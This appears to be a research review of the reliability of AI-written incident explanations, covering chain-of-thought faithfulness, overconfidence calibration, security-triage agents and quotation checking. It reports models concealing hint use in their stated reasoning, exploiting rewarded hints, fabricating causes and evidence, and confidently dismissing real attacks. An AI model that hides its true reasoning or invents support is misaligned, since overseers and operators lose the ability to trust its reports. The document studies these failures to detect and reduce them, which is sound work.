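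Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggestion and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

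The hint appeared in Claude's reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Relative to the easier of two question sets, the rates on the harder set were 44% lower for Claude and 32% lower for DeepSeek-R1. In another experiment, training rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six set-ups they appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

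*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary test questions, without planted hints, and that models trained to think at length are more faithful, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three such models were much more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, although that comparison tested only hints that appealed to a user's opinion. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) concerns a gap between the thinking text and the final answer in open models. An operator who receives only the finished narrative cannot see such a gap.

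Turpin, Chen and their colleagues used exam-style questions, and their method is hard to apply to incidents. They could detect an omitted hint because they had planted it and could compare the answers with and without it. If a ticket's title and the model both name the database as the cause, the model may have relied on either the title or the telemetry. An unfaithful rationale can also accompany a correct, well-supported cause, so the figures of 25% and 39% are weak evidence of how often models invent the causes of outages.

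### Explaining a bad day from sensor data

*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to incident work, in which models had to explain an unusual event from incomplete records. The events were 829 days on which a US college student's activity, sleep or mood was well below that student's usual level. The records were phone data and questionnaires from three earlier studies, StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience.

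The researchers gave each model one of three levels of evidence. The basic level covered activity, sleep and mood over three days, where available. The middle level added signs of interaction, such as phone use and conversations, and the full level added context, such as academic deadlines or location. Even the full records usually could not establish why the student had a bad day.

The study also used two prompts. The open prompt asked what may have contributed to the day and included mild reminders to flag weak evidence. The bounded prompt asked the same question but told the model to use only the listed evidence, propose only causes it could trace to the data, acknowledge gaps, and hedge when the evidence was weak. With three models, this design produced 18 explanations per day and 14,922 in total.

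Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each explanation against 16 yes-or-no questions about overreach, such as whether it named an unsupported cause or sounded too certain. The table shows the average percentage of questions answered "yes", first for the open prompt and then for the bounded one. A score of 12.5 means two faults out of 16. Zhu and colleagues do not report the share of explanations with at least one fault.

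| Model | Evidence | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Basic | 12.3 → 5.9 | 12.3 → 6.3 | 13.1 → 6.9 |
| | Middle | 11.7 → 7.2 | 2.3 → 3.8 | 12.3 → 8.4 |
| | Full | 12.3 → 6.7 | 1.6 → 2.5 | 1.6 → 2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Basic | 17.5 → 15.6 | 17.7 → 14.8 | 16.9 → 13.2 |
| | Middle | 17.5 → 14.9 | 14.3 → 12.8 | 15.1 → 16.0 |
| | Full | 15.9 → 13.9 | 14.4 → 10.6 | 9.0 → 9.3 |
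| GPT-5-nano | Basic | 21.1 → 7.0 | 19.3 → 6.4 | 19.4 → 7.4 |
| | Middle | 20.8 → 8.2 | 21.3 → 8.7 | 20.7 → 8.2 |
| | Full | 22.3 → 8.8 | 21.5 → 8.9 | 20.0 → 8.9 |

Telling the models to use only the listed evidence reduced overreach by about 40%, from an average of between two and three faults per explanation to about one and a half. GPT-5-nano improved most, by about 60% on each set of records, while Qwen improved by 6% to 18%. Llama's scores rose in three conditions, but they had started very low.

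The main fault was unsupported causes. With the open prompt, the checker answered "yes" to 30% to 39% of questions about causes, depending on the set of records, and almost never to questions about the order of events. Models usually described the unusual day correctly, then added stress, fatigue or social withdrawal as causes. One record marked as poor sleep listed an impossible 25.67 hours of sleep in a day, and GPT-5-nano still suggested possible causes.

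In another case, a student had barely moved and had slept almost 14 hours. With the bounded prompt, Llama wrote that the reason could not be determined conclusively, but it still offered interpretations and received five faults. The prompt may have encouraged this. The task was still to explain what had contributed to the day, and none of the six numbered rules included "no cause can be determined" as a complete answer. The prompt also suggested phrases such as "may suggest", so a model could follow the hedging rule and still name an unsupported cause. Zhu and colleagues point out that "may suggest stress" is still overreach if nothing in the record indicates stress.

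These scores depend on an automated checker. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 explanations and agreed with each other 75% of the time on whether an explanation had any fault, so it is not always clear where interpretation becomes overreach. All three models were small, and larger models may follow such instructions better.

### Would more evidence help?

If models invent causes because the input lacks them, more evidence should help when it contains the cause, but might not when it only adds detail. In the sensor study, fuller records made almost no difference to the average open-prompt score on StudentLife, but lowered it from 16.4 to 12.5 on GLOBEM and from 16.5 to 10.2 on CollegeExperience. GPT-5-nano overreached slightly more with the full records than with the basic ones on all three sets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that details such as deadlines can give a model material for a plausible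 story without showing what happened.

If models guess because right-or-wrong scoring rewards it, better evidence should only partly help. It makes the best guess more likely to be right, but when a search finds nothing decisive, the scoring still favours a guess. Kalai and colleagues make this point about models that can search. Naboulsi cites fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, which look up cases before they answer.

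If a model writes its reasons to fit an answer it reached some other way, more evidence could make the narrative more persuasive without making it more accurate, because a longer record contains more true details to cite. The extra evidence would improve accuracy only if it changed the model's answer.

The sensor study cannot distinguish between these predictions, because the students' records did not establish the true causes. Researchers could do so by staging faults, since they would know what they broke. They could give a model the same incident with and without the log line that shows the cause, and with and without credit for declining to name a cause.

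## How overconfident are the narratives, and can the confidence be corrected?

A guessed cause does less harm if the operator can see that it is a guess. Current models don't reliably label their guesses. In simulated security work, models have dismissed real attacks with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more. One method for correcting confidence, from 2023, worked well on average for cloud incidents, but it scores the diagnosis as a whole, so the operator still has to work out which sentence is weak.

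### Wording, stated figures and computed scores

Operators most often see confidence expressed in wording, such as "likely", "confirmed" or no hedge at all. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which machines became unreachable after an operating system upgrade. A model wrote, without hedging, that outdated firmware had caused a conflict and that updating it was essential. The real fault was in the operating system's code for assigning processors to groups.

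A model can also state a figure, such as "confidence: 0.9", if the prompt asks for one. The model generates this figure the same way it generates every other word, even though it looks like a measurement. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that training on human preferences can make such figures less reliable and more overconfident.

Software can compute a confidence score instead of asking the model for one. It can use token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigned to each word or word fragment it wrote. These partly reflect phrasing, since a model that puts all its probability on a full disk may still split it between "the disk was full" and "storage ran out". Software can also run the same diagnosis several times and count how often the same cause appears, or have a separate model judge the answer.

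Correcting a model's computed confidence score does not correct the text it writes. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a test of small models that look for anomalies in logs, applied two calibration methods to the probability of the model's "anomaly" label. It kept those results separate from the main scores, which were based on the models' written answers. An operator who reads the written answer does not benefit from a better probability unless software also changes the wording, as DeepFaith does by making a security report's language depend on confidence.

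### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts cases into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight for larger bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share correct − mean confidence|

Suppose a model makes 100 diagnoses, 60 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 40 with 0.6. Half of the diagnoses in each group are correct.

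| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | | | ECE = 0.28 |

A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of zero. This one is overconfident by 28 percentage points on average. An underconfident model can have the same ECE, so the score alone is not enough to tell whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

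A useful confidence score must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and a low ECE doesn't guarantee this. If the model had stated 0.5 for every diagnosis, its ECE would have been zero, but the scores would not have helped anyone choose which diagnosis to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes the same point about any model that always states its average accuracy.

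### PACE-LM, an early correction for cloud incidents

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, wanted a score that would work for any model that proposes causes. They assumed that they could see only the text of the proposal, because GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 did not reveal their token probabilities at the time. Their method has GPT-4 judge each proposed cause against past incidents:

1. Software searches 98,308 past incidents for descriptions that resemble the new one, and gives GPT-4 about 15 of them with their recorded causes.
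2. GPT-4 writes several analyses of whether these incidents provide enough evidence to reason about the new one, then answers yes or no several times. The share of "yes" answers is the evidence score. GPT-4 has not yet seen the proposed cause.
3. GPT-4 reads the proposed cause and analyses whether it is true, whether the past incidents support it and whether it has enough detail to be useful. It then rates the cause several times, and the average is the cause score.
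4. An optimisation step combines the two scores and sets the cut-offs between confidence levels that gave the lowest ECE on 2,000 other incidents.

The evidence score is there because GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate right ones when the past incidents were of little help.

The researchers tested the method on 3,000 further incidents, with causes proposed by three models. Some models received only the three most similar past incidents, and others received as many as a token limit allowed. The last four columns of the table give the ECE, and "fitted" means the optimisation step set the cut-offs.

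| Model proposing the cause | Correct causes | Cause score only | Cause score, fitted | Both scores | Both scores, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 8,000 tokens | 43.4% | 0.261 | 0.157 | 0.118 | 0.082 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 3 incidents | 23.7% | 0.327 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.084 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 3,896 tokens | 22.3% | 0.355 | 0.156 | 0.112 | 0.053 |
| text-davinci-003, 3 incidents | 25.6% | 0.459 | 0.219 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
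| text-davinci-003, 3,896 tokens | 30.5% | 0.395 | 0.189 | 0.176 | 0.072 |

The full method reduced the error by more than two-thirds in every row. Adding the evidence score reduced it more than fitting the cut-offs did. Much of the improvement therefore came from checking whether there was enough evidence before judging whether the cause was right.

These ECE figures do not prove that the method can tell good causes from bad ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 22.3% of the time with the longer history, so a program that always answered "22%" would have had an ECE close to zero, better than the 0.053 in the table. A human check of the GPT-4 causes that had received a confidence of 80% to 100% is more convincing. Reviewers rated 86% of them clearly or very similar to the real cause, whereas only 43.4% of all GPT-4's causes were correct. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 supplied the correctness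 labels in the main test. GPT-4 therefore both scored confidence and marked the answers, and any error common to the two tasks would make the method look better than it was.

The method also depends on past incidents. In the one high-confidence example that Zhang and colleagues show, a type of machine sometimes fails to come back after a reboot, and the model's text repeats the official cause almost word for word. A recurring fault like this suits a method that compares new incidents with old ones. The method will probably work less well for a company with few past incidents or an operator facing a new kind of failure.

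### Confidence in newer systems

Several systems from 2026 replace or restrict the model's stated confidence instead of calibrating it. In a prototype of *ARGUS*, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model gave its own confidence score. The score was uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same scenario, so the designers replaced it with a label that software computes by rule. The label rises with the share of the agent's queries that succeeded and with the number of other sources that contributed, such as written procedures and similar past incidents. "Very High" requires every query to succeed and at least two other kinds of source.

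This label is consistent, but it measures how well the search went. In a trial with ten staged faults, the rule rated seven diagnoses "Very High" and three "High". Raters judged eight diagnoses fully correct and two partly correct, and both partly correct ones had been rated "Very High". In one of these, every query succeeded but the agent missed a relevant configuration file. Ten cases are too few to show that the label misleads people in general, but they show that a smooth search can still end in an incomplete diagnosis. Of six engineers who saw the reports, two found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. Several wanted a label that missing evidence could lower and that could never exceed what the evidence supported.

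In security triage, software that trusts a model's stated confidence can dismiss real attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's computers and let Gemini models close any alert that they judged benign with a confidence of at least 0.7. The models closed 90% of the false alarms, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks they saw. A stricter rule required a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9 from the detection software. It recovered only a third of the lost attacks, so the models must have stated a confidence of at least 0.9 when they dismissed the rest.

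Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. In the final design, alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it still had to judge in one set of simulations, but it dismissed four in a new set. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) also reports, from simulations, that poorly matched confidence displays increased missed attacks. But the detectors in that study were conventional machine-learning systems, which do not write narratives.

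Agreement between repeated runs can mislead too. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity and gave GPT-4.1 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack. A method that took the majority decision from three investigations of each alert dismissed 54.2% of the attack alerts. A single short investigation dismissed 40.4% and used less than a fifth as many tokens.

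Repeated runs can make the same mistake. In single runs of the loop used in the three-run method, GPT-4.1 dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Three runs that all search in the wrong place will therefore tend to agree that nothing is wrong. Majority voting also counts a 3–0 result the same as a 2–1 result, so the experiment does not show whether unanimous decisions were more reliable than split ones.

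Asking GPT-4.1 to review its own decisions made them less accurate overall. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones. Another, in which the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, corrected 25 and overturned 132. Tsegai and colleagues designed a system with a separate judge, which did much better. The judge read the proposed decision, another agent's challenge and the evidence, and could request more searches. It corrected 31 wrong decisions without reversing a right one, and the whole system missed only 3.1% of attack alerts. These results may not apply to other attacks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning.

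The comparison suggests that a review works better when the reviewer doesn't start from the first model's reasoning. In PACE-LM, GPT-4 similarly assesses the evidence before it is given the proposed cause.

*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) describes a way to correct overconfidence inside the model by identifying the components involved in confident errors and altering their activity. This method improved calibration and preserved accuracy on five multiple-choice tests. Incident diagnosis is open-ended, though, and companies that use a commercial model over the internet usually cannot change its internals.

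### How often current models guess

The most recent figures on guessing come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual quiz on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, divides a model's wrong answers by all its answers that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. Scores range from 0% for a model that always admits ignorance to 100% for one that always guesses wrongly instead.

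| Model | Effort setting | Published | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November 2026 | 59% |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

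These rates cover only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 must have given wrong answers to about 17%, judging by its overall score of 48, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The difference between the models is still large, and it shows that a model can know a great deal without guessing half the time when it doesn't know the answer.

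The quiz is only indirect evidence about incident narratives. Its questions cover facts that a model could have learned in training, whereas the cause of a new outage has to come from the telemetry. Tran and colleagues trace most of the errors in their study to sparse context and limited outside evidence. A model might decline to answer when it can't recall a date and still misread a log. The quiz also counts wrong answers but doesn't measure the model's confidence in them, which could be 0.5 or 0.95.

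Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a more direct test, ITBench-AA, in which agents examine saved records of 59 failures in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. The score depends on which faulty components the agent names, so it measures whether the diagnosis is right but doesn't test the agent's confidence.

### Which sentence is doubtful?

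A model can have an ECE of zero and still be badly overconfident about the cause, which is the claim the operator acts on. Suppose a model writes 100 narratives, each with nine statements copied from telemetry and one cause, and gives every claim a confidence of 0.95. All 900 copied statements are right, but only 50 of the 100 causes are. Altogether, 950 of the 1,000 claims are right, which matches the stated confidence of 0.95, so the ECE is zero.

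*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The model it tested was right every time in most conditions, with an average confidence of 75% to 85%, so it seemed slightly underconfident. The exception was a set of cases that mixed signs of Alzheimer-type dementia and depression, where it got four of nine right with an average confidence of 72.8%. Nine trials are too few for a reliable rate, but the overall average would not have shown the problem at all.

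A single score for a whole narrative is also ambiguous. If five claims are independent and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Four certain claims and one with a 59% chance of being right would give the same score. An operator who saw only "59%" would not know whether to check all five claims or only one.

Claim-level confidence would require software to split the narrative into statements that can be right or wrong separately. "The database slowed because a disk filled up" contains three claims, that the database slowed, that a disk filled up and that the full disk caused the slowdown. The telemetry might show the slowdown and the full disk without showing that one caused the other, so the causal claim needs its own score.

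The scores would then need to be tested against what investigators later established. Causes would need to be scored separately from times and measurements, because good results on those easier claims could hide errors about causes. If the cause is wrong, the account of how the trouble spread and the proposed repair are probably wrong too, so treating the three as independent would misstate the risk. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues for examining the whole chain of reasoning because an overconfident error early on often leads to a wrong final answer.

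Collecting enough confirmed causes takes time. If causes stated at 0.9 are right 90% of the time, a random sample of 100 will usually be between 84% and 96% correct, which is just precise enough to rule out 80%. One engineer in the *ARGUS* interviews reported about 30 incidents a month. At that pace, collecting 100 causes would take more than three months, even if every cause were stated at 0.9 and investigators confirmed the true cause of every incident. A new model or a revised prompt could make the results out of date before then.

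An agent can use a rough confidence score sooner, when choosing what to do next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that fetching more evidence, asking for clarification or abstaining can prevent errors that a confidence estimate alone cannot. If an agent is unsure whether the full disk slowed the database, it can check whether the slowdown began before the disk filled, which would mean the full disk did not start it.

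## How does quoting evidence work, and what does a genuine quotation prove?

If a model quotes evidence for each claim in a narrative, an operator can start with those quotations when deciding which sentences to doubt. When software finds a quotation in the source, the match proves that the record contains those words, but not that the claim follows from them. Recent models are much better at quoting real text than at quoting text that supports their claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer medical questions from clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them.

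### The procedure

The method goes back to GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters from the AI company DeepMind. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained it to answer questions from web pages and to follow each answer with the title of a page and an exact quotation from it. A version for incidents could work as follows:

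1. Software numbers the lines of the source, such as a log or a ticket, and keeps an unaltered copy.
2. The prompt tells the model to give, for each claim, the number and exact text of the lines that support it.
3. Software splits the narrative into claims and flags any claim that has no span.
4. Software looks for each span in the stored copy. A span that occurs there character for character is a verbatim match.
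5. If a span fails, software rejects the narrative, asks the model to try again or drops the claim.
6. A person or another model judges whether the remaining spans support their claims.

Riddell and colleagues found fabricated evidence in about half of their traces. The fourth step would catch much of it, because an invented alert would not match anything in the list of alerts.

The third step is harder than it looks, because writers don't cite a source in every sentence. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written research reports, uses a model to trace each uncited sentence back to the earlier sentences it depends on, then check it against their sources. In the paper's example, one sentence reports the efficiency of a solar cell and cites a source, but the next explains what caused the improvement without citing one. An incident narrative could easily have the same gap,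 with a quotation for the symptom and none for the cause, so a quoting system should require a separate quotation for every causal claim.

### Which methods rule out a fabricated quotation?

When the model copies a quotation, it can make mistakes or invent text, and software can only detect the error afterwards. Fabricated quotations cannot occur if software does the copying or controls which words the model can write.

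| Method | How it works | Fabricated quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Quote first, then conclude | The model copies relevant passages, software checks them, and the model writes from those that pass | Detectable |
| Cite while writing | The model writes a claim, then copies a span for it | Detectable |
| Cite while writing, with constrained decoding | The same, but software blocks any word that would depart from the source | Impossible |
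| Find citations afterwards | The model writes without quoting, then search software picks a passage for each claim | Impossible |
| Give line numbers | The model names the lines, and software inserts their text | Impossible |

Constrained decoding restricts each quotation as the model writes it, allowing only continuations that occur in the source. GopherCite used this method. Without it, the model copied quotations perfectly about 75% of the time after a short period of training.

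Constrained decoding can guarantee that a quotation is genuine, but it does not guarantee that the quotation supports the answer. Menick and colleagues tried it on a version of the model that they had shown a few examples but not trained to quote. On questions that asked for explanations, human raters found only 21% of its answers both plausible and supported by the quotation. When software instead picked passages by their word overlap with the model's answers, 42% were. The best trained version reached 67% on these questions and 80% on short factual ones.

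*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods in a system called FullCite, where each citation had to name a document and quote a span from it. The first method relied on the prompt alone. The second used constrained decoding and restarted the answer up to three times if the model broke the format. The third let the model write freely, then replaced any inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the document the model had named.

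The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a model's citations that are correct with the share of the correct citations that it found. The first number in each pair is for documents and the second is for spans.

| Method | Model | General facts (ASQA) | Biomedicine (BioASQ) | Expert questions (ExpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | Qwen3-8B | 34 / 13 | 58 / 6 | 56 / 6 |
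| | Gemma 3 12B | 18 / 12 | 37 / 29 | 42 / 16 |
| Constrained decoding | Qwen3-8B | 75 / 55 | 43 / 17 | 66 / 27 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 39 / 30 | 39 / 21 | 56 / 27 |
| Repair afterwards | Qwen3-8B | 81 / 62 | 49 / 24 | 54 / 28 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 53 / 42 | 43 / 21 | 44 / 30 |

The models were better at citing the right document than the right span in every case, partly because they had few documents to choose from, between one and two per question on average for ASQA and five for BioASQ. An incident model may therefore correctly cite the payments log but miss the specific line the operator needs. The models also cited earlier documents more often. With the prompt alone, about 82% of the BioASQ citations pointed to the first two of the five documents.

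Stricter methods also produced more refusals. If every retry failed, FullCite replied that it could not answer from the documents. It did so on 57% of the ASQA questions with constrained decoding and 42% with repair, but almost never with the prompt alone. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that many of these documents did not state the answer explicitly. If so, refusing was correct, and a refusal would serve an operator better than an invented cause. Both models were small, and larger ones may need fewer retries.

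Repairing a quotation can hide a misreading. In one of FullCite's examples, the model wrote "responsive" where the source had "responsible", and the software restored the original sentence. It accepts a replacement if the two versions share at least 70% of their distinct words. If one word differs in a ten-word log line, the versions share nine of eleven distinct words, or 82%. So if the model misread "backup succeeded" and quoted it as "backup failed", the software would insert the correct line beside a claim that the backup failed. The operator might notice the contradiction, but the software would have removed the misquotation, which was the clearest sign of the error.

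### Quoting before concluding

EvidenT, a system from the financial data company Bloomberg, has the model collect its evidence before it writes. Kabra, Kim and colleagues (*EvidenT*, 2026) developed it after a month-long trial of a workplace assistant in which 55 people asked about 4,000 questions. The assistant sometimes invented links, and sometimes cited a real document that did not contain the cited text.

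In EvidenT, a model first copies relevant passages from the documents and gives a link for each. Software then calculates what share of each passage's five-word runs appear in the linked document. If more than 70% do, it keeps the passage. If only some do, it cuts the passage down to the matching part. If none do, it searches the other documents for the text and corrects the link, or drops the passage if it finds nothing. In a second call, the model writes the answer from the remaining passages.

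On about 500 questions from the trial, ordinary prompting produced links to documents outside the search results in 31% of answers by Llama 3.1 8B and 18% of answers by Llama 3.3 70B. EvidenT produced none. Kabra and colleagues call this a 0% hallucination rate, but that rate covers only links, and an answer with valid links can still contain an unsupported claim. The share of answers that cited at least one document chosen by experts rose from 52% to 77% for the smaller model and from 73% to 93% for the larger one. The extra steps added about two seconds to a ten-second answer.

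The software had to correct wrong links in 24% of cases for the smaller model and 13.5% for the larger one. Checking the passages before the model writes has a clear advantage here, because bad passages never reach the second step, so no conclusion can rest on them.

The 70% rule is looser than a verbatim match. A 30-word passage contains 26 runs of five words. If the model changes one word in the middle, five runs no longer match, but the other 21 (81%) do, so the software would keep the passage with the wrong word. Raising the threshold to 90% reduced the unsupported text that got through from 0.6% to 0.2%, but it also lowered the share of passages kept from 91% to 81%.

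### Citing afterwards, or by line number

Adding citations after an answer is finished tends to produce more of them than citing while writing. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* and similar surveys treat adding them afterwards as a separate family of methods, and *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) compares the two approaches. On one set of questions, a simple prompt that added citations to a finished answer scored 0.78 for coverage, compared with 0.27 for a simple prompt that asked for them during writing. But a search that starts from a finished claim looks for text that resembles the claim. If the narrative gives a full disk as the cause, the search will favour lines that mention disks, whether or not a disk was involved in the incident.

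Line numbers are the simplest way to prevent fabrication. In *SafeLLM* (2026), one prompt has the model end its response with only the numbers of the relevant lines in a guideline, and another has it copy the lines word for word. A model that gives only numbers cannot misquote, but it can write 41 instead of 14, and software will then insert a genuine line unrelated to the claim. Asking for both the number and the text catches this error, because the two won't match.

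How much these safeguards matter depends on the model. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025) tested how well a range of open models could copy the shortest passages that supported a claim, using 186 pairs of claims and texts in Czech and Slovak. Mixtral 8x7B gave invalid output for 61.8% of the pairs, often because it did not copy the text exactly. Larger models usually did better, but gpt-oss-120b did worse than its size suggested. In the 2026 medical test, by contrast, every quotation from Gemini 3.8 Flash matched its source character for character. Software will therefore rarely have a fabricated quotation to catch when the best current models quote clean English text, but companies that run small models on their own machines still need the check.

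### Whitespace, cut-off lines and repeats

Logs are harder to quote than guidelines. A log line may contain tabs, control characters and long identifiers, and a model may turn a tab into a space without changing the meaning. EvidenT's prompt requires the model to reproduce every tab and line break. Zhang and colleagues instead accept small differences in formatting, symbols and capital letters. This looser rule made little difference for Claude Opus 5, whose quotations were exact 99.5% of the time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 45% were exact and another 24% passed only under the looser rule. Software that checks log quotations can safely ignore extra spaces, but not differences in digits, minus signs or units.

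Partial matches are riskier. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which concerns citations in scientific papers, describes a check that first looks for an identical sentence and then accepts a quotation that is part of a source sentence. In a log, "errors: 1" is part of "errors: 1200", so a model could quote the first and pass the check. Zhang and colleagues also accept an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation, which can remove the word "not". Requiring the model to quote whole log lines avoids both problems.

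Long logs often exceed a model's input limit, so software shortens them. Quotations should be checked against the shortened text, because a check against the full log may accept a line that the model never received. A claim that something is absent, such as "There were no errors before the release", has no line to quote, and the errors may be in the part that the software removed. Such a claim needs a record of a search through the full log.

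Repeated lines create a different problem, because a failing service can write the same message thousands of times and matching the text alone doesn't show which occurrence the quotation refers to. This matters if the first message came before the suspected cause. Lawyers face a similar problem with page references. The instructions in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of tools that detect false legal citations, count a correct quotation with the wrong page number as false. A quoting system for logs can apply the same rule to line numbers. Even then, a match doesn't establish that the line has the right time, unit or source for the claim.

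### A two-line log

The following log is invented. It records a new release of a shop's payments service and a failure in its checkout service.

| Line | Time | Service | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | payments | release 4.8 finished |
| 2 | 14:02:55 | checkout | request to payments timed out after 5 s |

Suppose a model writes, "The release exhausted the connection pool," and quotes line 1. A connection pool is a fixed set of open connections that a program reuses, for example to reach its database. When all of them are busy, new requests must wait, which could cause the timeout in line 2. The explanation is plausible and the quotation is exact, but the log contains no mention of a connection pool.

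| Claim | Quoted text | Verbatim match | Claim support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payments release finished at 14:02:10 | Line 1 | Yes | Full |
| Checkout timed out 45 seconds after the release finished | Lines 1 and 2 | Yes | Full, if the two clocks agree |
| The release caused the timeout | Lines 1 and 2 | Yes | Order of events only |
| The release exhausted the connection pool | Line 1 | Yes | None, beyond the fact of a release |
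| The connection pool was exhausted | "payments: no free connections" | No | None, because the line does not exist |
| The payments release finished | "release 4.8 completed" | No | Full from line 1, which the model misquoted |

The last row shows that verbatim matching can also reject a good claim. If the software then drops the claim, the operator misses a fact they need, so it is better to retry.

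A third line reading "connection pool: 50 of 50 in use" would support the claim that the pool was exhausted, but it would not show that the release was responsible. The engineers would need further evidence for that, such as normal readings before the release or a recovery after they reversed it.

A genuine quotation may not support the claim it is attached to. In evaluating GopherCite, Menick and colleagues built a baseline by pairing correct answers with a random sentence from the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Every quotation was genuine and came from the right page, but raters found only 3.5% of the pairs plausible and supported. The first sentence of the page scored 19%, and a passage chosen by people scored 83.5%.

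The 2026 medical test gives more recent figures. The last column of the table also counts claims that a model judge could fully support after searching for better quotations in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Fully supported by it | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
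| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the shortfall came from details the quotation did not cover. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation. Its quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. This problem was more common in long sentences. Opus wrote more of these than GPT-5.4, but it also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. Support improved for most models when the prompt required quotations to cover every point in the sentence.

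The high figures in the last column show that the models had usually read the missing evidence and failed to quote it. This is less likely to hold for incidents. Zhang and colleagues built their questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained the answers, whereas a log may not contain the cause. They also counted how often a model turned an association into a cause, and found only 12 such cases among 3,145 claims that were not fully supported. But guidelines mostly recommend treatments, while an incident narrative has to name a cause, which gives a model far more opportunity to make this error.

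### Checking whether the evidence supports the claim

Checking that a quotation is verbatim takes only a simple text comparison, but checking that it supports a claim requires judgment. One option is an entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another. These models are fast and need little compute. Kabra and colleagues decided against them because their usual training data consists of image captions and everyday sentences, which differ greatly from a company's technical documents. A classifier trained without logs may fail to classify "50 of 50 in use" as support for the claim that a pool is exhausted.

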